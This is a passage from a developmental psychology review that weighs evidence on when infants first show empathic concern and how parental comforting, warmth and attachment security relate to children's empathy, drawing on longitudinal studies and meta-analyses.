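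Davidov and colleagues found the opposite on two of these points. In their sample, concern was either unrelated to infants' own distress or associated with less of it, and reactions to the mother, the experimenter and the video were related to one another from three months. They also had a coder rate silent clips of six-month-olds without knowing what the infants were watching. The coder still saw much more concern when the infants were watching someone in distress.

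The early scores predicted later behaviour too. Each extra point for concern at six months nearly tripled the odds that an infant would try to help at 18 months. *Predicting autism from young infants' empathic responding*, a study of 60 infants, found that those later diagnosed with autism had responded less than the others to a person acting out distress, but no less to other people's joy. These findings make it unlikely that the coders were scoring meaningless frowns. They don't show that the infants felt concern, because, as Paulus and colleagues point out, an infant who is easily affected by others may develop concern only later.

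Neither comparison condition is ideal. Davidov's coders gave three-month-olds an average concern score of 0.25 across the textbook reading and the babbling video, so some sober faces clearly had nothing to do with distress. A laughing adult may have the opposite effect, making infants smile and so lowering their concern scores.

Paulus and colleagues' data support Hoffman's timetable more than his explanation of it. Of the 73 children who took the mirror test at 18 months, 45% passed by touching their noses. Those who passed showed no more concern for the experimenter than the others did. They showed slightly more for their mothers, but the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is less strict. It seems fair to conclude that infants react to people in pain from about three months, and that by 14 to 18 months many of them show concern by either side's standard.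 It is still unclear whether the earlier reactions include any real concern.

### Infants in Uganda and the UK

Most of this research comes from cities in rich countries, where mothers do much of the infant care. Vreden and colleagues, who measured concern with the staged accidents described earlier, compared 44 infants from villages beside a Ugandan forest with 49 from the York area. Most of the Ugandan families farmed for their own food, and relatives, neighbours and older children helped to look after the infants. The UK infants' main carers were their mothers and fathers.

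At nine months, each infant saw the mother pretend to hurt herself. At 18 months, the infant saw the mother and an experimenter each do this on different days. The adult hit a finger with a toy hammer, pinched it in a clipboard, or, in the UK only, bumped a foot or knee on furniture. She made a sound of pain, rubbed the spot and looked back and forth between it and the infant. After about 30 seconds she said, "Look, I hurt myself!" In the neutral version, she gave only a mild "Ooh!"

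The coders measured how long infants looked concerned rather than how intensely, so that less expressive infants would not seem less caring. A Ugandan researcher checked a fifth of the Ugandan recordings and mostly agreed with the UK coder about facial expressions. Comforting included patting or hugging the adult, handing her a toy, and saying something like "Oh oh!"

| Infants who | Uganda | UK |
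|---|---|---|
| looked concerned for their mother at 9 months | 37% | 25% |
| looked concerned for their mother at 18 months | 54% | 43% |
| looked concerned for the experimenter at 18 months | 44% | 48% |
| comforted their mother at 9 months | 16% | 9% |
| comforted their mother at 18 months | 37% | 25% |
| comforted the experimenter at 18 months | 12% | 7% |

Comforting became more common with age in both places, and infants comforted their mothers more often than they comforted the experimenter. The share of time they spent looking concerned did not reliably increase with age and was similar for both adults. Infants who looked concerned for longer at nine months were no more likely to comfort anyone at 18 months, which is somewhat inconsistent with Davidov and colleagues' finding that early concern predicts later help.

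The sites did not differ reliably in how much concern or comforting infants showed. However, Ugandan infants comforted others somewhat more often in every comparison, and samples of this size could easily miss a real difference.

The one clear difference between the UK and Ugandan infants was when they offered comfort. Among the 30 infants who comforted someone at 18 months, 77% of those in the UK did so before the adult said that she was hurt, while 69% of those in Uganda did so afterwards. Vreden and colleagues suggest that Ugandan mothers at this site put more weight on obedience, so their infants may respond more readily to an explicit statement. They call this speculative because they did not measure how each family dealt with emotions. The procedure also differed a little. UK mothers heard their cues through an earpiece, whereas in Uganda a researcher quietly told the mother what to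 do, which could have distracted some infants.

Even at 18 months, most infants at both sites did not comfort anyone. Small children may comfort each other even less in everyday life. In the London nursery that Bulgarelli and Jones describe, children under three mostly reacted with indifference when a classmate cried.

### Does concern need a history of care?

If Davidov and colleagues are right about three-month-olds, the first appearance of concern cannot depend on the long history that several care theories describe. A three-month-old has not yet formed a clear attachment to one person, cannot follow an explanation of why another child is crying, and has had little chance to practise anyone's way of comforting. These experiences could still explain why some children later show more concern than others. Mikulincer and Shaver's theory is the easiest to reconcile with an early start, because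 it assumes an inborn caregiving system that insecurity can block.

Still, a three-month-old has already received a fair amount of care. A baby fed eight times a day has had about 700 feeds by then, and someone held her during most of them. Newborns have had far less care, but even they differ. Bulgarelli and Jones cite a study in which the newborns of depressed mothers reacted less to other infants' crying. That difference could reflect the first days of care, the pregnancy or inheritance, and the reaction is only emotional contagion rather than concern.

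If Paulus and colleagues are right instead, concern first appears after more than a year of care. That timing would fit the care theories, but also a capacity that simply matures in the second year. In their study, infants with more sensitive mothers showed a larger increase in concern for the experimenter between 10 and 14 months, but not in concern for their mothers. In *Which Aspects of Parenting Predict the Development of Empathic Concern During Infancy?*, Orlitsky, Davidov and colleagues examined mothers' responsiveness to distress separately from their affection.

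Differences between infants in concern were also fairly stable in Davidov and colleagues' study, with a correlation of .29 between 3 and 18 months. Inherited dispositions could explain this stability, but so could parents who keep treating their child in much the same way, so researchers study twins and adopted children to separate the two.

The similar results in Uganda and the UK make it less likely that concern requires one particular arrangement, such as a mother who provides nearly all the care. But infants in both places had people looking after them, so the results cannot show that concern would develop without care. To find out whether concern can develop without much care, researchers have to study children who received very little.

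## Long-term studies of parents and children

Most children have someone who feeds them, holds them and comes at least some of the time when they cry, but families differ a good deal in how they do this. Developmental psychologists have used those differences to study which part of parenting predicts concern for others. For example, researchers would rate a mother high in warmth if she laughs with her baby and plainly enjoys him, even if she is slow to respond when he cries. They would rate a mother high in responsiveness to distress if she soothes her baby quickly, even if she shows him little affection for the rest of the day.

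Many studies have combined a mother's warmth and her responsiveness in a single measure. Ainsworth's original scale for maternal sensitivity rated how well a mother timed her responses to her infant's signals, but not her warmth. Wright and colleagues note that later scales have commonly included both. Researchers have also often combined a mother's response to crying with her response to babbling or reaching for a toy. If such a study finds that sensitive mothers have more empathic children, nobody can tell which behaviour mattered.

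The regulation and copying accounts both give some reason to expect comforting to matter most. Affection during play would not teach a child to manage distress or to comfort others, though it might make her more willing to listen to her parents.

### Comforting and affection compared

Davidov and Grusec (2006), in *Untangling the links of parental responsiveness to distress and warmth*, measured parents' responsiveness to distress separately from their warmth in the families of 106 children aged six to eight. Children whose mothers responded well when they were upset showed more empathy and more prosocial behaviour. Mothers' warmth did not predict empathy, but it predicted how well children managed positive emotions and, for boys, how readily other children accepted them.

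Davidov and Grusec's finding that warmth did not predict empathy is more convincing because warmth did predict other outcomes. If they had measured warmth badly, it should not have predicted anything.

Davidov and Grusec also found support for the regulation account. Children with more responsive mothers were better at managing negative emotions, and this statistically explained at least part of the link between the mothers' responsiveness and the children's empathy. Children with more responsive fathers also managed negative emotions better, but Davidov and Grusec reported the link with empathy only for mothers. If regulation were the whole explanation, we would expect fathers' responsiveness to predict empathy too, although a weak indirect effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 106.

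Davidov and Grusec measured parents and children at the same stage rather than following them over time, so they could not tell whether the mother's responsiveness or the child's ability to cope with being upset came first. A seven-year-old who copes well is presumably easier to comfort, which may make her mother look more responsive.

Orlitsky and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by starting much earlier. They studied 165 Israeli infants, apparently the same ones Davidov and colleagues described in *Caring babies*. Coders used recordings of mothers with their infants at three and six months to score how each mother responded when her infant was upset, how she responded to the infant's other signals, and how much affection and pleasure she showed when the infant was not upset. The researchers then used staged injuries and a video of a crying baby to measure the infants' concern.

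Speidel and colleagues had predicted that only responsiveness to distress would matter once they considered it together with affection and responsiveness to other signals, and that is what they found. They describe the result as a link between responsiveness at three and six months and empathy at 12 and 18 months. The analysis in effect compared infants whose mothers were equally affectionate and equally responsive to other signals, but differed in how they responded to crying. It also took account of how much concern the infants had already shown, which makes it less likely that the link arose because unusually concerned three-month-olds drew better care from their mothers.

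Paulus and colleagues would object that a three-month-old's furrowed brow is not concern. This objection matters less here than it does for claims about when concern begins, because both sides accept that many infants show real concern by 18 months. Adjusting for the early expressions also removes some of the initial differences between infants, whatever those expressions mean. It remains unclear whether the link between caregiving and concern lasts beyond infancy.

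Other researchers have found similar links. *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development* describes a study in which infants with more responsive mothers at 10 months paid more concerned attention to others at 18 months and showed less personal distress. The regulation account predicts this combination. In a second study, mothers' responsiveness and the good mood that mother and infant shared at 9 and 14 months predicted empathy at 22 months. Because the predictors included both responsiveness and shared enjoyment, this study is less useful for distinguishing the role of comforting from that of warmth.

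Speidel and colleagues also cite several studies that link parental warmth with empathy in early and later childhood. However, warm mothers also tend to be responsive, so in studies that measure only warmth, the link may be due to comforting.

### Callous-unemotional traits in the Wirral study

Wright and colleagues expected much the same result as Orlitsky's team but got a different one. The families they studied came from the Wirral in north-west England, which includes both deprived inner-city districts and affluent suburbs. The full study recruited 1,233 first-time mothers during pregnancy. The researchers selected a smaller group for closer observation, deliberately including more mothers at high psychosocial risk, and filmed 272 of them with their infants when the infants were 29 weeks old.

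Each recording lasted 15 minutes. Mother and infant played for seven minutes with a toy of the mother's choice and then for eight minutes with a standard set. Coders rated each mother from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- **Sensitivity to distress** was how consistently, promptly and suitably she responded to crying or fretting.
- **Sensitivity to non-distress** was how well she responded to the infant's other signals.
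- **Positive regard**, the study's measure of warmth, covered behaviour such as smiling at the infant and laughing with him.
- **Intrusiveness** was how far she imposed her own agenda, for instance by not letting him handle a toy he was reaching for.

Only 207 of the infants became upset, for an average of just over two minutes. The other 65 showed no distress, so their mothers' responses to it could not be scored. The researchers kept these families in the study and used the mothers' other ratings and background to account statistically for the missing scores.

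At 14 months, 265 of the infants had a usable classification from the Strange Situation. Their mothers answered questions about the children's callous-unemotional traits at ages two and a half, three and a half, and five. The researchers combined the answers into one score. They adjusted for neighbourhood deprivation, the mother's age, her depression, psychological abuse by her partner, and how fearfully the infant had reacted to an unpredictable mechanical toy.

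| Rating of the mother at 29 weeks | Simple correlation with traits | Effect after adjustment | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to distress | −.27 | −.20 | .008 |
| Positive regard | −.25 | −.18 | .023 |
| Sensitivity to non-distress | −.19 | −.13 | .088 |
| Intrusiveness | .09 | −.05 | .461 |

The adjusted effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. An effect of −.20 means that a child whose mother was one standard deviation more sensitive to distress would, on average, score a fifth of a standard deviation lower on the traits. On a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 42nd. The *p* value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

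These effects are small. The model that included sensitivity to distress explained 14% of the variation in traits. Intrusiveness predicted almost nothing, yet the model that included it still explained 11%. Most of the explained variation therefore came from the background factors, and sensitivity to distress added perhaps three percentage points. The researchers found no sign that the association with early parenting had weakened by age five.

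Warmth predicted the traits about as well as comforting did. When Wright and colleagues tested whether each rating predicted the traits beyond what all four ratings had in common, positive regard did (*p* = .036) and sensitivity to distress did not (*p* = .165). They concluded that warmth may have been the stronger predictor. I would not read much into the order, because the two ratings correlated at .71 and so shared about half their variance. Few mothers can have been high on one and low on the other, so a few families could have changed which rating was the stronger predictor.

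The two kinds of parenting also interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. Children had raised scores when their mothers were low in both sensitivity to distress and positive regard. Children were not at particular risk if their mothers were slow to comfort them but visibly delighted in them, or if their mothers soothed them well but smiled little. Adding the interaction raised the explained variation to 17%. If the relationship is causal, helping a struggling mother with either would benefit her child. Wright and colleagues say the interaction needs replication.

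#### Why the infant study and the Wirral study may differ

One possible reason is that the studies measured different outcomes. Orlitsky and colleagues had coders watch infants respond to someone in pain, whereas measures of callous-unemotional traits also cover guilt and other things besides concern. A child who has a happy relationship with his mother may want to please her and feel bad when he misbehaves, which would lower his callous-unemotional score even if he cared no more than other children about a stranger's hurt finger.

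The ratings may also be biased because only the mothers described the Wirral children. A mother who was delighted with her baby at seven months may well describe the child generously at four years, which would make warmth look more important than it is. Wright and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with comforting, since mothers who are less sensitive to distress may also notice less empathy in their children.

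The measure of comforting was also rather weak. A baby who frets over a toy is only mildly distressed, and his mother's response may be a poor guide to what she does when he is frightened or hurt. The researchers checked whether the ratings were less reliable for infants who had cried only briefly, and found that sensitivity to distress correlated with sensitivity to non-distress at between .64 and .75, however long the crying had lasted. This consistency is reassuring, but the correlations also suggest that the coders were largely measuring a general quality of the mother's behaviour. For the 65 infants who never cried, the analysis had to use ratings that included warmth, which would blur the distinction further.

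For these reasons, Orlitsky and colleagues have the better evidence on whether comforting matters more than warmth for concern itself. Their result matches that of a trial of foster care for children from institutions, in which sensitivity to distress, but not warmth, predicted lower callous-unemotional traits in early adolescence. Wright and colleagues' study is still a good reason not to dismiss warmth, especially for children who get little comfort.

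#### No link through attachment

The Wirral study supported only the first step of the attachment account. Mothers who were less sensitive to distress were slightly more likely to have insecure or disorganised infants. But the infants' attachment was almost unrelated to their later traits, with correlations of .07 for insecurity and −.01 for disorganisation. The effect of the mother's behaviour also did not depend on whether the child was secure.

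Wright and colleagues suggest that sensitive care may help children in two separate ways. Through attachment, it may help them regulate emotion with a caregiver, and apart from attachment, it may help them understand and respond to people more generally. They also say that attachment might affect the traits only after infancy, or only in children who already have conduct problems. Dividing infants into a few categories may also have hidden a weak relationship between attachment and the traits.

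### Following children into adulthood

Very few researchers have followed children into adulthood. Koestner, Franz and Weinberger did so in a 26-year study published in 1990. They found that parents' behaviour when a child was five predicted the child's empathic concern at 31. People showed more concern as adults if their fathers had been involved in looking after them and their mothers had tolerated their dependency.

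Tolerating dependency roughly means accepting a child's clinging and requests for help instead of pushing him to manage alone. This is fairly close to responsiveness to distress, so the result fits the findings from infancy. The finding about fathers is harder to compare with other work because Orlitsky's, Wright's and Stern's teams observed only mothers. These fathers were raising five-year-olds in the mid-1960s or earlier, when men did less child care than they do now. A man who chose to care for his child then may have been unusually caring, and the child could have inherited some of that disposition.

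Stern and colleagues followed their 184 American adolescents for almost as long, and observed them more closely. Stern describes the procedure in *25-Year Longitudinal Study Shows Mothers’ Empathy for Teens May Predict Teens’ Empathy* (2024), an interview with the Society for Research in Child Development. At 13, each adolescent asked their mother for help or advice about a problem. Coders rated how engaged the mother was, how accurately she understood the problem, and how much help and emotional support she gave. Every year until the age of 19, the adolescents came in with their closest friend, who brought a problem of their own, and coders looked for the same behaviour in the adolescent.

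The researchers saw adolescents on both sides of much the same kind of conversation, needing support from their mothers and responding to friends who needed it from them. This makes the link between mothers' support and adolescents' empathy for their friends a good test of whether people treat others as their parents treated them. The mothers' support is also closer to responsiveness to distress than to warmth, because the researchers watched each mother when her child needed something from her.

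About a decade later, the researchers sent questionnaires to participants who had children. Those who had been more supportive of their friends in late adolescence reported more supportive parenting. Parents who reported more supportive parenting also reported more empathy in their children, who were between three and eight.

The evidence for the last step is the weakest, because the same person described both the parenting and the child. Parents who think of themselves as kind and supportive may like to think of their children that way too. Although the study began with 184 adolescents, the later steps use data only from the smaller number who had become parents.

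Readers can also easily overestimate how much empathy such a chain could pass on. Three links connect the grandmother's support to the grandchild's empathy. If each were a correlation of .3, and nothing else connected the two, the overall correlation would be only about .03 (.3 × .3 × .3). Stern and Allen (2024) are suitably careful in the text of *A 25-year study reveals how empathy is passed from parents to teens*, writing that supportive parents "may foster" empathy in their children.

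The adolescents' friendships may also have influenced their empathy. Stern thinks teenagers use close friendships to practise caring for people. Boele, Van der Graaff and colleagues (2019), in *Linking Parent–Child and Peer Relationship Quality to Empathy in Adolescence*, combined earlier research and found that adolescents' empathy correlated at .29 with the quality of their relationships with peers and at .18 with the quality of their relationships with parents. The correlation for parents corresponds to about 3% of the variance in empathy. The higher figure for peers does not show that friends have more influence than parents, because an empathic teenager will also find it easier to make and keep good friends.

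Adolescence may be late to look for the effects of care. Speidel and colleagues cite a study in which empathic concern was already stable between 14 and 17. The researchers in Virginia first observed children asking their mothers for advice at age 13, when each mother and child had been influencing each other since the child was born.

### How children affect their parents

Children also influence how their parents care for them. If babies who are easy to soothe receive better care and also grow up to show more concern for others, care and concern will be correlated even if the care had no effect.

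Infants differ very early. Wright and colleagues cite earlier work on the Wirral children, which found that those who showed less preference for a face over an object at five weeks had more callous-unemotional traits at two and a half years. Parenting has had little time to affect a child by five weeks. An infant who looks at faces less may also benefit less from his mother's attention, and she may find it harder to tell what he needs.

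Negative emotion does not always predict less concern. In one study that Speidel and colleagues cite, infants who were more easily upset later showed more empathy, with the help of good emotion regulation. Mothers of such infants also get more practice at comforting, and researchers have more instances of comforting to rate.

The clearest evidence that children change their parents' behaviour comes from studies that measure both repeatedly. Researchers can then test whether a mother's behaviour at one visit predicts a change in her child by the next, and vice versa. Speidel and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Partington and Hastings that did this with two North American samples. Mothers' warmth and reasoning predicted children's later concern, but children's concern also predicted their mothers' later behaviour. When boys showed more concern, their mothers later reasoned with them less,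 perhaps because they thought the boys no longer needed it.

This result could mean that studies underestimate the effects of parenting, although children's influence on their parents is usually cited as a reason to think those effects are exaggerated. If mothers explain other people's feelings mainly to the boys who seem not to care, a researcher who visits once may find that these explanations are associated with less concern, even if every explanation does some good.

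The effects of parenting can also depend on a child's temperament. Wagers and Kiel (2019), whose work Speidel and colleagues also describe, followed toddlers who differed in inhibition, or wariness of new people and situations. Among toddlers low in inhibition, those with warmer mothers later showed more empathy. Among highly inhibited toddlers, those whose mothers reasoned with them more showed less empathy. Perhaps a long explanation of someone's pain adds to a wary child's alarm, much as Hoffman thought too much pressure does. The mothers of inhibited toddlers may also have explained more because their children weren't responding. Either way, an average across all the toddlers would hide the difference between the two groups.

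Older children can also affect how empathic their parents are. *The Dynamic Interplay among Maternal Empathy, Quality of Mother-Adolescent Relationship* reports on mothers and adolescents who were questioned six times. Mothers whose adolescents reported more conflict with them had lower empathy later. Conflict and the adolescents' antisocial behaviour also made each other worse over time. A mother who shows little empathy towards a difficult 13-year-old may therefore have shown much more when he was six.

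The same uncertainty applies to attachment. Five studies of parents' empathy and their children's attachment security give an overall correlation of .27, which accounts for about 7% of the variance. Parents' empathy probably contributes to their children's security, but a secure child must also be easier for her parents to understand, because she shows plainly when she is upset and accepts comfort.

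Parenting scores can partly reflect the child's own behavior. In *The relationship between maternal and infant empathy*, coders rated "responsive parenting" by watching mother and infant together for cooperation, harmony and a good mood. A cheerful, cooperative infant would raise his mother's score, and he might also do well on the empathy test, which researchers gave him at the same visit.

### Mothers' reports, small samples and shared genes

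Some researchers have avoided relying on mothers to rate their own children. In Orlitsky and colleagues' study, coders rated the infants' concern directly. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which children reported on their own callous-unemotional traits at the age of ten. Children whose mothers had been more aware of their states of mind at eight months reported fewer of these traits. Self-reports at that age have their own problems, but they do not depend on the mother's mood.

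Upshaw, Kaiser and Sommerville (2015), in *Parents’ empathic perspective taking and altruistic behavior predicts infants’ arousal*, measured infants' emotional arousal by how much their pupils widened, which neither mother nor infant could easily influence. They showed 49 infants aged 12 or 15 months videos of other babies. The infants' pupils widened by 0.31 mm during a video of a crying baby, compared with 0.17 mm for a laughing one and 0.08 mm for a calm one. The infants who reacted most to other babies' emotions had parents who said they were good at seeing other people's point of view and often helped others.

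This solves one problem but leaves others. Wide pupils show that an infant is aroused, but arousal could equally lead to concern or personal distress. The parents also described how they treat people in general, so their responses to their own baby's crying are unknown.

Small samples are a common weakness in this research. *The relationship between maternal and infant empathy* reports that responsive parenting fully explained the link between mothers' and infants' empathy, but the study had only 33 pairs. At that size, a measured correlation of .3 is compatible with a true value from about −.05 to .58. With 165 infants, as in Orlitsky and colleagues' study, the range would be about .15 to .43. A sample of 33 pairs could easily miss an important direct link between two variables, so it cannot show that a third variable fully explains their relationship.

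Larger samples and longer follow-ups do not rule out the possibility that shared genes explain part of the link between parents' caregiving and children's empathy. Wright and colleagues say they cannot rule out shared genetic influences on the mothers' sensitivity and the children's traits, and the broadcaster KQED makes a similar point about the three-generation study. Adding a generation does not solve this problem, because grandchildren inherit genes from their grandmothers too. Adjusting for an infant's earlier concern, as Orlitsky and colleagues did, removes only the inherited differences that have already appeared by then.

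The contrast between comforting and affection is weak evidence against the simplest genetic explanation. If mothers passed on a generally kind disposition, their affection should predict their children's concern about as well as their comforting does, and in two of the studies it did not. But a mother could pass on something more specific, such as a tendency to be moved by other people's distress. Her comforting would then be linked to her child's concern even if the child learned nothing from being comforted.

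## Studies of attachment security and empathy

Researchers can observe how a mother responds to crying only if her baby cries while they are watching. Many have instead assessed whether the child is securely attached, since security is supposed to reflect the care a child has received. On average, secure children show somewhat more empathy than insecure ones, but the size of the difference depends a good deal on how researchers measure empathy and who answers their questions.

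### From the Strange Situation to the classroom

Shaver and colleagues describe an influential early study by Kestenbaum, Farber and Sroufe (1989). The children went through the Strange Situation at 12 and 18 months, and researchers later observed them with their preschool classmates. Children who had been secure as infants were more empathic and prosocial than those who had been avoidant, but not more than the resistant group. Sroufe had reported in 1983 that teachers of children in this sample saw empathic responses as characteristic of the secure children and uncharacteristic of the avoidant ones, with the resistant children in between.

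Researchers observed both the children's attachment in infancy and their behaviour at preschool age, so a mother who thought highly of her child could not have raised both scores, as she could have in many later studies.

Mikulincer and Shaver's theory predicts that both anxious and avoidant people will give little help. The results only partly support this, since the resistant children did about as well as the secure ones. Bohlin, Hagekull and Rydell (2000) found the same pattern when parents and teachers rated the prosocial behaviour of eight- and nine-year-olds. However, Seibert and Kerns (2015) found that children with secure histories were more prosocial than those with disorganised histories, but no more prosocial than those with avoidant or resistant histories. Grouping all insecure children together could easily hide a difference that exists for only some of them.

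### Does security come before concern?

Even if secure children are more empathic, their empathy could be what makes them more secure. Panfile and Laible tested for influence in both directions in *The influence of attachment security on preschool children's empathic concern* (2013). They observed the concern of 69 children at 42 and 48 months as the children heard a baby crying. At both ages, mothers described their child's attachment using the Attachment Q-Set, a pack of cards that a mother or observer sorts by how well each describes the child.

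The analysis amounts to two equations:

concern at 48 months = *a* + *b* × (security at 42 months) + *c* × (concern at 42 months)

security at 48 months = *d* + *e* × (concern at 42 months) + *f* × (security at 42 months)

Researchers call this a cross-lagged analysis because *b* and *e* each link one trait to the other at a later time. A positive *b* means that if two children were equally concerned at 42 months, the more secure one tended to be more concerned six months later. A positive *e* would mean that concerned children later became more secure. Panfile and Laible found that earlier security had a significant effect on later concern, but found no significant effect of earlier concern on later security. They concluded that security predicts concern and not the reverse.

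That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. With 69 children, a correlation has to reach about .24 to be statistically significant. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of .19 only about one time in three, so concern could have had a modest effect on security that the study missed.

Relying on mothers' reports makes the comparison even less fair. A mother who sorts the same cards twice in six months will probably sort them similarly, leaving little change in security for concern to predict. A child's reaction to a crying baby probably varies more between visits. Security could therefore appear to predict concern better than concern predicts security, even if the two influenced each other equally. Mothers may also rate an affectionate, easygoing child as secure, in which case the Q-Set partly measures temperament.

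It is also odd that security and concern did not correlate significantly at either age, because we would expect some relationship on the same day if security helps a child to feel concern. Still, the researchers observed concern directly, whereas their earlier study of three-year-olds relied on mothers' ratings. In that study, security was linked only indirectly, through empathy, to whether the children helped an experimenter who was looking for a dummy to soothe a crying baby.

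### Toddlers, siblings and null results

Van der Mark and her colleagues twice observed how Dutch girls in their second year responded when their mother and an unfamiliar adult each pretended to be in distress. They ran eight tests for a link with attachment security, covering two kinds of behaviour towards two people at two ages. The only significant result was that secure girls showed more concern for the unfamiliar adult at the second visit. If there were no true relationship and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

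The finding may also reflect wariness more than caring. Pannebakker (2007), in *Morality from infancy to middle childhood*, followed up these girls, 131 of whom had taken part at the start, and reports that those with a more fearful temperament had also shown less concern for the stranger. A secure girl may have been less nervous about an unfamiliar adult. Pannebakker calls the links between parenting and concern in the toddler data "disappointingly weak". So measuring parenting directly does not always give clearer results than measuring attachment, at least when researchers do not separate responsiveness to distress from other kinds of sensitivity.

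Other studies of toddlers have had mixed results. Bischof-Köhler (2000) found that toddlers who had been securely attached as infants were more likely to show concern for an experimenter and to help her. But Carter and colleagues (1999) found no relationship between one-year-olds' behaviour in the Strange Situation and their mothers' reports of their empathy or prosocial behaviour.

Studies of siblings have had similarly mixed results. Teti and Ablard (1989) left children aged two to seven in an unfamiliar room with a younger sibling. Children whose mothers rated them as more secure were more likely to comfort the younger child. But two studies that used the Strange Situation, one of four-year-olds and one of six-year-olds, found that secure and insecure children treated their younger siblings in much the same way.

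Whether mothers rated attachment does not fully explain why some studies find the link and others do not. In one study, security in the Strange Situation at age two predicted how children behaved towards a peer three years later, but not the feelings they reported when they looked at emotional photographs. In another, both parents' ratings of attachment were unrelated to teachers' reports of prosocial behaviour.

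*Attachment and the Development of Prosocial Behavior in Children and Adolescents* (Costa Martins, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 studies and also found inconsistent results. It gives two different counts of the studies with a significant association, nine and 11. Small studies often miss small effects, so neither count is necessarily evidence against attachment theory.

### The pooled results

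A meta-analysis averages the correlations from different studies instead of counting which ones were significant. *A meta-analysis of child-parent attachment in early childhood and prosociality* (Deneault, Hammond and Madigan, 2022) combined 35 studies of 4,611 children and found a correlation of .19 between security with the mother and prosocial behaviour. The children were between one and about four and a half years old when their attachment was assessed. For fathers, the correlation was .11, based on only six studies and 402 children, and the difference between the parents was not statistically significant.

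Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance:

*r*² = .19 × .19 = .036

A correlation of .19 means that security and prosocial behaviour share just under 4% of their variance. If both followed a bell curve, about 56% of the more secure half of children would also be in the more prosocial half, compared with 44% of the less secure half. The average study in this analysis had about 130 children. If the true correlation were .19, studies of that size would find a significant result about six times in ten, which is close to what Costa Martins and her colleagues found in their review. The conflicting results are therefore roughly what a small but real association would produce.

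Prosocial behaviour can have motives other than concern, though. In a study by Kim and Kochanska that Costa Martins and colleagues include, children who were both insecure and unempathic showed especially little prosocial behaviour. An unempathic child with a secure relationship may still help because she is used to cooperating with her parents.

Other meta-analyses have looked at empathy itself. *Linking attachment to empathy in childhood and adolescence* (Li, Ran and Chen, 2021) combined 159 correlations from 50 studies of 29,653 young people. *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents* (Xu and colleagues) also included 50 studies, with 212 correlations and 24,572 participants, but it searched Chinese databases as well and excluded patients and studies of attachment to pets. *Attachment Style and Empathy in Late children, Adolescents, and Adults* (De Sanctis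 and Mesurado, 2022) included only self-report studies. Besides the overall results for parents and peers given earlier, Boele and colleagues reported a separate figure for adolescents' attachment to their parents.

| Meta-analysis | Ages | Secure | Avoidant | Anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deneault and colleagues (mothers) | 1–9 | .19 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | 0–18 | .27 | negative | no clear link |
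| Xu and colleagues | 2–20 | .26 | −.10 | .03 |
| de Sanctis and Mesurado | 9–47 | .22 | −.22 | −.11 |
| Boele and colleagues (parents) | 10–20 | .20 | – | – |

The first row gives correlations with prosocial behaviour and the others give correlations with empathy.

The similar figures for security are weaker evidence than they seem, because the analyses share some data. For example, a survey of 6,301 Chinese adolescents supplies more than half of de Sanctis and Mesurado's participants for secure attachment, and Xu and colleagues appear to use it too. Xu and colleagues also adjusted their correlations upwards to allow for unreliable measures. If both questionnaires in a study had a reliability of .80, an adjusted correlation of .26 would correspond to an observed one of about .21.

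Avoidant attachment is associated with lower empathy in all three analyses that examined it, but the estimates are imprecise. De Sanctis and Mesurado's 95% confidence interval runs from −.39 to −.02. For anxious attachment, their interval and Xu and colleagues' both include zero. De Sanctis and Mesurado suggest that anxious people may be very empathic when they want acceptance and much less so when another person's distress overwhelms them. The unclear result for anxious attachment may also be due to how empathy is measured. An anxious teenager who becomes upset whenever a friend is upset could score high on affective empathy even if she mostly feels personal distress.

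### Which kind of empathy, and how researchers measured it

Xu and colleagues used a three-level model, which allows for one study contributing several correlations from the same children. The model separates variation due to chance, differences between results within a study, and differences between studies. For secure attachment, about 70% of the variation was between results within the same study, and 25% was between studies. Results from the same group of children could therefore differ considerably depending on which kind of empathy or attachment the researchers measured.

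| Meta-analysis | Type or measure of empathy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Cognitive empathy | .26 |
| | Affective empathy | .16 |
| | Basic Empathy Scale (questionnaire) | .37 |
| | Interpersonal Reactivity Index (questionnaire) | .19 |
| | Tasks | .22 |
| Boele and colleagues | Questionnaires | .19 |
| | Tasks | .11 |
| | Observation | .07 |

The figures from Xu and colleagues are for secure attachment, while those from Boele and colleagues are for the quality of adolescents' relationships with their parents more generally.

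In Xu and colleagues' analysis, security was more closely related to understanding feelings than to sharing them. Several of the studies they included tested how well young children understand emotions. In one, attachment at age one predicted whether children understood at six that a person can have mixed feelings. This result is about cognitive empathy, so the figure for affective empathy (.16) is probably a better guide to empathic concern, although it may include some personal distress. Boele and colleagues found a correlation of .17 between empathic concern and the quality of adolescents' relationships with their parents.

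Xu and colleagues also found a higher correlation in published studies (.28) than in unpublished ones (.15), although their test for publication bias showed no serious problem. Correlations were higher in eastern countries (.31) than in western ones (.21). Xu and colleagues suggest that people in eastern cultures define themselves more through their relationships, which could strengthen the link between attachment and empathy. The correlation did not depend reliably on the child's age or sex, or on whether the attachment was to parents or peers.

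### When one person answers both questionnaires

Most of the participants in these analyses were adolescents, and most described both their relationships and their own empathy. These self-reports can be correlated even if attachment security and empathy are unrelated. A girl who likes to present herself well may say that she trusts her parents and that she feels sorry for people in trouble. Another girl may score low on both questionnaires because she filled them in on a day when she was angry with everyone.

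If the correlation were mainly due to shared bias, it should be smaller when someone else assesses empathy. In Boele and colleagues' analysis, it was .19 with questionnaires and .07 with observation, although the estimate for observation came from only four samples and had a confidence interval of −.03 to .16. A modest bias could explain the whole difference of .12, because a tendency to answer favourably that accounted for 12% of the variation in each questionnaire would produce a correlation of that size by itself.

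But other results suggest that bias is not the whole explanation. The correlation was as high when parents described the relationship (.19) as when adolescents did (.18), though only five samples had parents' reports. Observation can also lower a correlation because a few minutes of behaviour are a less reliable guide to a person's usual empathy than a long questionnaire. The true association may therefore lie between .07 and .19.

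Not all studies that observe empathy have found weak links with attachment security. In their 2021 review of moral emotions, Costa Martins and colleagues describe research in which teenagers who were secure at 14 gave their friends more empathic support in observed conversations between 16 and 18. The less secure teenagers developed these skills more slowly. But friends asked the secure teenagers for more support, so some of the difference may be because they had more chances to give it.

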